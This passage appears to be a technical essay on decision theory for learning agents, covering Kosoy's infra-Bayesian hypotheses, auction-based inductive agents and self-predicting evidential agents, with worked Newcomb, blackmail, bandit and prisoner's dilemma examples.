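In the comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy objects to decision theorists who take the agent's model for granted. If Kosoy is right, advising a learner to follow CDT is incomplete without a procedure for getting the causal graph. The need for this procedure is easy to miss in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent already knows how the predictor works. Kosoy would instead ask what payoff a complete learning agent can guarantee in the long run.

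Chris Leong, another commenter, replied that one can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that they are separate. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, and its formula for the volume of a sphere is useful whether or not space is. This is a fair reply for an agent that is given a good causal model, but it doesn't help one that has only its own record, which several causal graphs may fit equally well. Demski agreed with Kosoy that the two problems belong together, but doubted that Kosoy's solution covers enough cases.

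### Hypotheses that leave something open

An ordinary Bayesian learner uses hypotheses that give a probability to everything it might observe, and its strongest guarantees require one of them to be true. An agent can't expect to have a true hypothesis of this kind about a world that contains predictors as complex as itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel developed, allows a hypothesis to specify some probabilities and say nothing about the rest. Such a hypothesis H gives a set of probability distributions H(π) for each policy π. The policy's value is its expected utility under the worst of them:

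V(π, H) = min E_μ[U], over all μ in H(π)

This value is a guarantee, because the policy earns at least that much on average if the hypothesis is true. The agent looks for the policy with the best guarantee. If it can learn its hypotheses and one of them is true, it eventually earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans, so the theory needs an unusual rule for updating. Suppose a fair coin lands tails and the agent receives a fixed payment, or it lands heads and the agent chooses a safe or a risky action. The hypothesis allows two possibilities:

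| | Tails | Heads, safe action | Heads, risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Second possibility | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Before the toss, planning to play safe guarantees 1.5 (the second possibility is worse) and planning to take the risk guarantees 2.5. If the agent sees heads and forgets about tails, playing safe guarantees 3 and taking the risk guarantees 0, so it changes its mind. Aryal and colleagues explain that under the infra-Bayesian rule, the agent keeps the value of the branch that didn't happen as a fixed amount. Here that is half the tails payment, 5 in the first possibility and 0 in the second. The totals are then the same as before the toss, so the agent sticks to its plan.

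Kosoy applies the theory to repeated XOR blackmail. Let p be the probability of termites in a round and c the damage they do. Two incomplete hypotheses matter:

- Termites come with probability p whatever the agent does. The hypothesis says nothing about letters. An agent that refuses to pay is guaranteed an average of −pc.
- If the agent pays, termites don't come. The hypothesis says nothing about when letters arrive. In the worst case none ever does and there are termites in every round, so the guarantee is only −c.

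With a 1% chance of termites and $1,000,000 of damage, these guarantees are −$10,000 and −$1,000,000. Always paying loses $10,990 a round on average, so an agent that eventually does at least as well as the first guarantee doesn't always pay. The agent never refutes the second hypothesis, which fits everything it observes, but that hypothesis's guarantee is too low to affect what the agent does.

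The argument depends on judging policies over whole rounds. Termites always come in the rounds when a letter arrives and the agent refuses, so the first hypothesis is true only of all rounds taken together. Once a letter has arrived, paying is certain to cost just $1,000 under the second hypothesis. An agent that started its reasoning afresh at that point would pay.

The infra-Bayesian agent thus makes CDT's choice in this problem without a causal graph. It does this by evaluating policies before it sees the letter, as updateless decision theory does. H(π) describes what may happen to an agent with policy π, but does not specify whether the policy causes it or is only evidence of it. One can also write these hypotheses as joint beliefs about actions and observations, in the style of EDT.

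### The first working version

Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian learner with Bayesian agents on two bandit problems. In one, two arms each give a reward of 1 or 0, and an unknown process resets their chances of giving 1 every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 a round. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that started out certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

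In the other problem, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no probability to being in a risky world, whereas the Bayesian agents start with one. Some of these are greedy, always playing the arm with the higher expected value, and others use Thompson sampling. Regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy for somebody who knew the world:

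| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
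| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution reduced its reward because it kept avoiding the better arm.

These results are about robustness, and neither bandit has a predictor. The Newcomb test, in which the agent had nothing to learn, comes down to a calculation. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the clear one, the policy earns

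10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when α is above 0.55, so the agent switches to one box there. The program handles only problems without states, so it can't yet play XOR blackmail, where the agent acts after seeing whether a letter has come.

### Slow predictors, steep discounting and early commitments

Demski doubted that Kosoy's agent would settle on one choice in Newcomb's problem with a slow predictor, and asked Kosoy about this case. While the agent takes both boxes, it is drawn to a hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff for taking one. Once it takes one box, it is drawn to a hypothesis that predicts an extra $1,000 for taking both. Kosoy answered that the agent will learn to one-box, but this depends on the predictor being simple enough for the agent to have a complete hypothesis about it.

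Kosoy accepted two-boxing for an agent that discounts the future steeply. Demski objected that such an agent regrets its policy, because in every round it wishes it were predictably a one-boxer. In any case, Kosoy's guarantees are for agents that discount very little, because an agent that starts out ignorant and cares only about the near future has no time to learn.

Demski then proposed that an agent could decide early in its deliberation, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. The agent could practise on smaller problems to learn when deciding early is beneficial. Kosoy at first objected that such a powerful agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite, but Demski pointed out that it would have no reason to do so.

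Kosoy then described how an infra-Bayesian agent might learn to be predictable, using a prisoner's dilemma against a predictor. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and simulates the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that need more computation than the predictor can perform. The agent can learn the hypothesis that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs no such programs. Learning this guarantees the agent the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is the best available if it can't exploit the predictor. To learn it, the agent must consider from the start that running a program can have side effects on the world.

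Counterfactual mugging is harder. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it gives the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Kosoy doesn't see how an agent could learn from observation that its reward depends on what it would have done in a case that didn't arise. If the agent can commit before the toss, it can test whether committing increases its reward. Demski worried that an inexperienced agent would make a stupid commitment and be stuck with it forever. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time. Demski agreed that this would mostly work, but hoped for a version without an arbitrary cut-off. Kosoy isn't convinced that every sophisticated agent has to solve this problem.

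The exchange does not settle the case that gives value-based learners the most trouble, in which a predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. Kosoy thinks an incomplete hypothesis could describe such a predictor but would be complex and hard to learn.

### Testing recommendations by their results

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* avoids the causal quantity by defining rewards only for actions the agent takes. Its agents can test their hypotheses by holding an auction:

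1. Each hypothesis recommends an action and names a reward. It bids that reward, or all its wealth if it has less.
2. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest bid. That hypothesis pays its bid and receives whatever reward the action brings.
3. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In round n, the hypothesis at position i on the list might get 1/(n × i²). These allowances add up without limit over time, so no hypothesis is ruined for good, but the amount per round shrinks towards zero.

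Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor that foresees each choice with 90% accuracy. Dividing the winnings by $1,001,000 puts them between 0 and 1, as the theory requires. A hypothesis that recommends one box and bids 0.89 earns about 0.90 on average, so its wealth grows. If the agent usually takes one box, the opaque box is full on about 90% of rounds. A causal theorist might therefore expect $901,000 from taking both boxes, and a hypothesis that recommends this would bid 0.90. It can outbid the first hypothesis, but each time it wins it gets back only about 0.10 on average. It soon runs out of money and can win again only when its allowance has built up.

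The paper's Simplified Adversarial Offer shows the motive for giving up counterfactual rewards most clearly. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. No agent can know what both options pay and choose the better one, because its choice would change which is better. In the auction, "take the first option and get 0.5" is right every time, and the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the 0.5. Under a standard from bandit theory, by which a learner should do nearly as well as if it had always taken the best option, this agent loses 0.5 every round.

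These agents calculate neither E[U | a] nor E[U | do(a)], but their behaviour generally agrees with EDT. That seems to include paying the blackmailer. If each decision starts when a letter arrives, paying always costs $1,000 and refusing always costs $1,000,000, so the agent learns to pay. If it instead chose a policy of paying or refusing before each round, it would find that refusing saves $990 on average. The theory takes the list of options as given, so whoever sets up the problem decides whether the agent learns to pay or refuse.

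When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each trying only to do well in the current round, they can settle on mutual cooperation or on outcomes barely better than mutual defection. Learners that minimise regret always end up defecting.

### Scoring whole policies

A learner that compares whole policies doesn't need to know what a single action causes. It would learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It would also learn to refuse blackmail, provided it averaged its payoffs over all rounds and not only those in which it received a blackmail letter.

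Aryal and colleagues' agent has a list of candidate policies, some of them random mixtures of actions, and draws its action from the policy with the best guarantee. They report that this also finds the best policy in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The list doesn't have to include exactly that mixture, because nearby ones earn almost as much. Going to Aleppo with probability p earns 20p − 15p² on average, which peaks at 6.67 and is still 6.65 when p is 0.7.

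The difficulty is the number of policies. An agent with two actions in each of 20 situations has more than a million policies, even if it never randomises. It can't try each one for long enough to measure its average reward, so it has to assume that similar policies earn similar rewards or, like Aryal and colleagues' agent, already have a model of what each policy earns.

The choice between the two rules then arises again for policies. A learner that averages its rewards under each policy estimates E[U | π], which differs from E[U | do(π)] if something influenced both the policy and the outcome. The agent in the kitten example was following the evidential rule for policies. It expected to refuse a kitten, took this as a sign of good health and skipped the doctor.

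### Agents that predict themselves

The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can't avoid choosing a rule. To choose an action, such an agent must extract from its model of the universe what it would observe after each one. Let h be its history so far, e its next observation, and w its confidence in each possible universe λ. The evidential and causal predictions are

Σ w(λ | h, a) P(e | h, a, λ)

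Σ w(λ | h) P(e | h, a, λ)

In the first, the agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, while in the second it learns about the universe only from observations. This is the same as the difference between P(K | a) and P(K) in the older theories.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to a universe where the other player always makes the same choice as it does, and 0.4 to one where the other player chooses by tossing a fair coin. It considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect in either universe. If it cooperates, the evidential chance that the other player does too is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it defects, the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Cooperating is then worth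 1.6 and defecting 1.4. An agent that held the other player's chance of cooperating at 0.5 whichever it chose would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. They leave out functional decision theory and rules that condition on whole policies, partly because these are hard to formalise in their framework.

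The rule makes a difference only if the agent believes that its policy and its environment are connected. If its prior treats them as independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring universes with short programs always treats them as connected. A universe where two agents share code takes a shorter program to describe than one where each has its own code.

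They also concede that one could build an ordinary agent that behaves identically to the evidential agent, by making it certain of a single environment whose causal effects match the evidential agent's predictions. Kosoy's one-boxing reward learner can be described in the same two ways.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies a closely related agent that also follows the evidential rule but plans only one step ahead. It predicts its later actions instead of assuming that it will control them. This is useful for a robot that cleans up nuclear sites, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. A standard planner would keep going back into those rooms because it assumes that it will act as planned, while a robot that predicts its own actions can learn that it will misbehave there.

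The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself enough. In Wyeth's example, an agent on an island wants to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose getting across is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −10. An agent that thinks it is 90% likely to swim values jumping in at 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum.

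Wyeth stated a theorem that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices does almost as well as the best possible policy. Wyeth later found that the proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and now thinks the theorem is false as stated.
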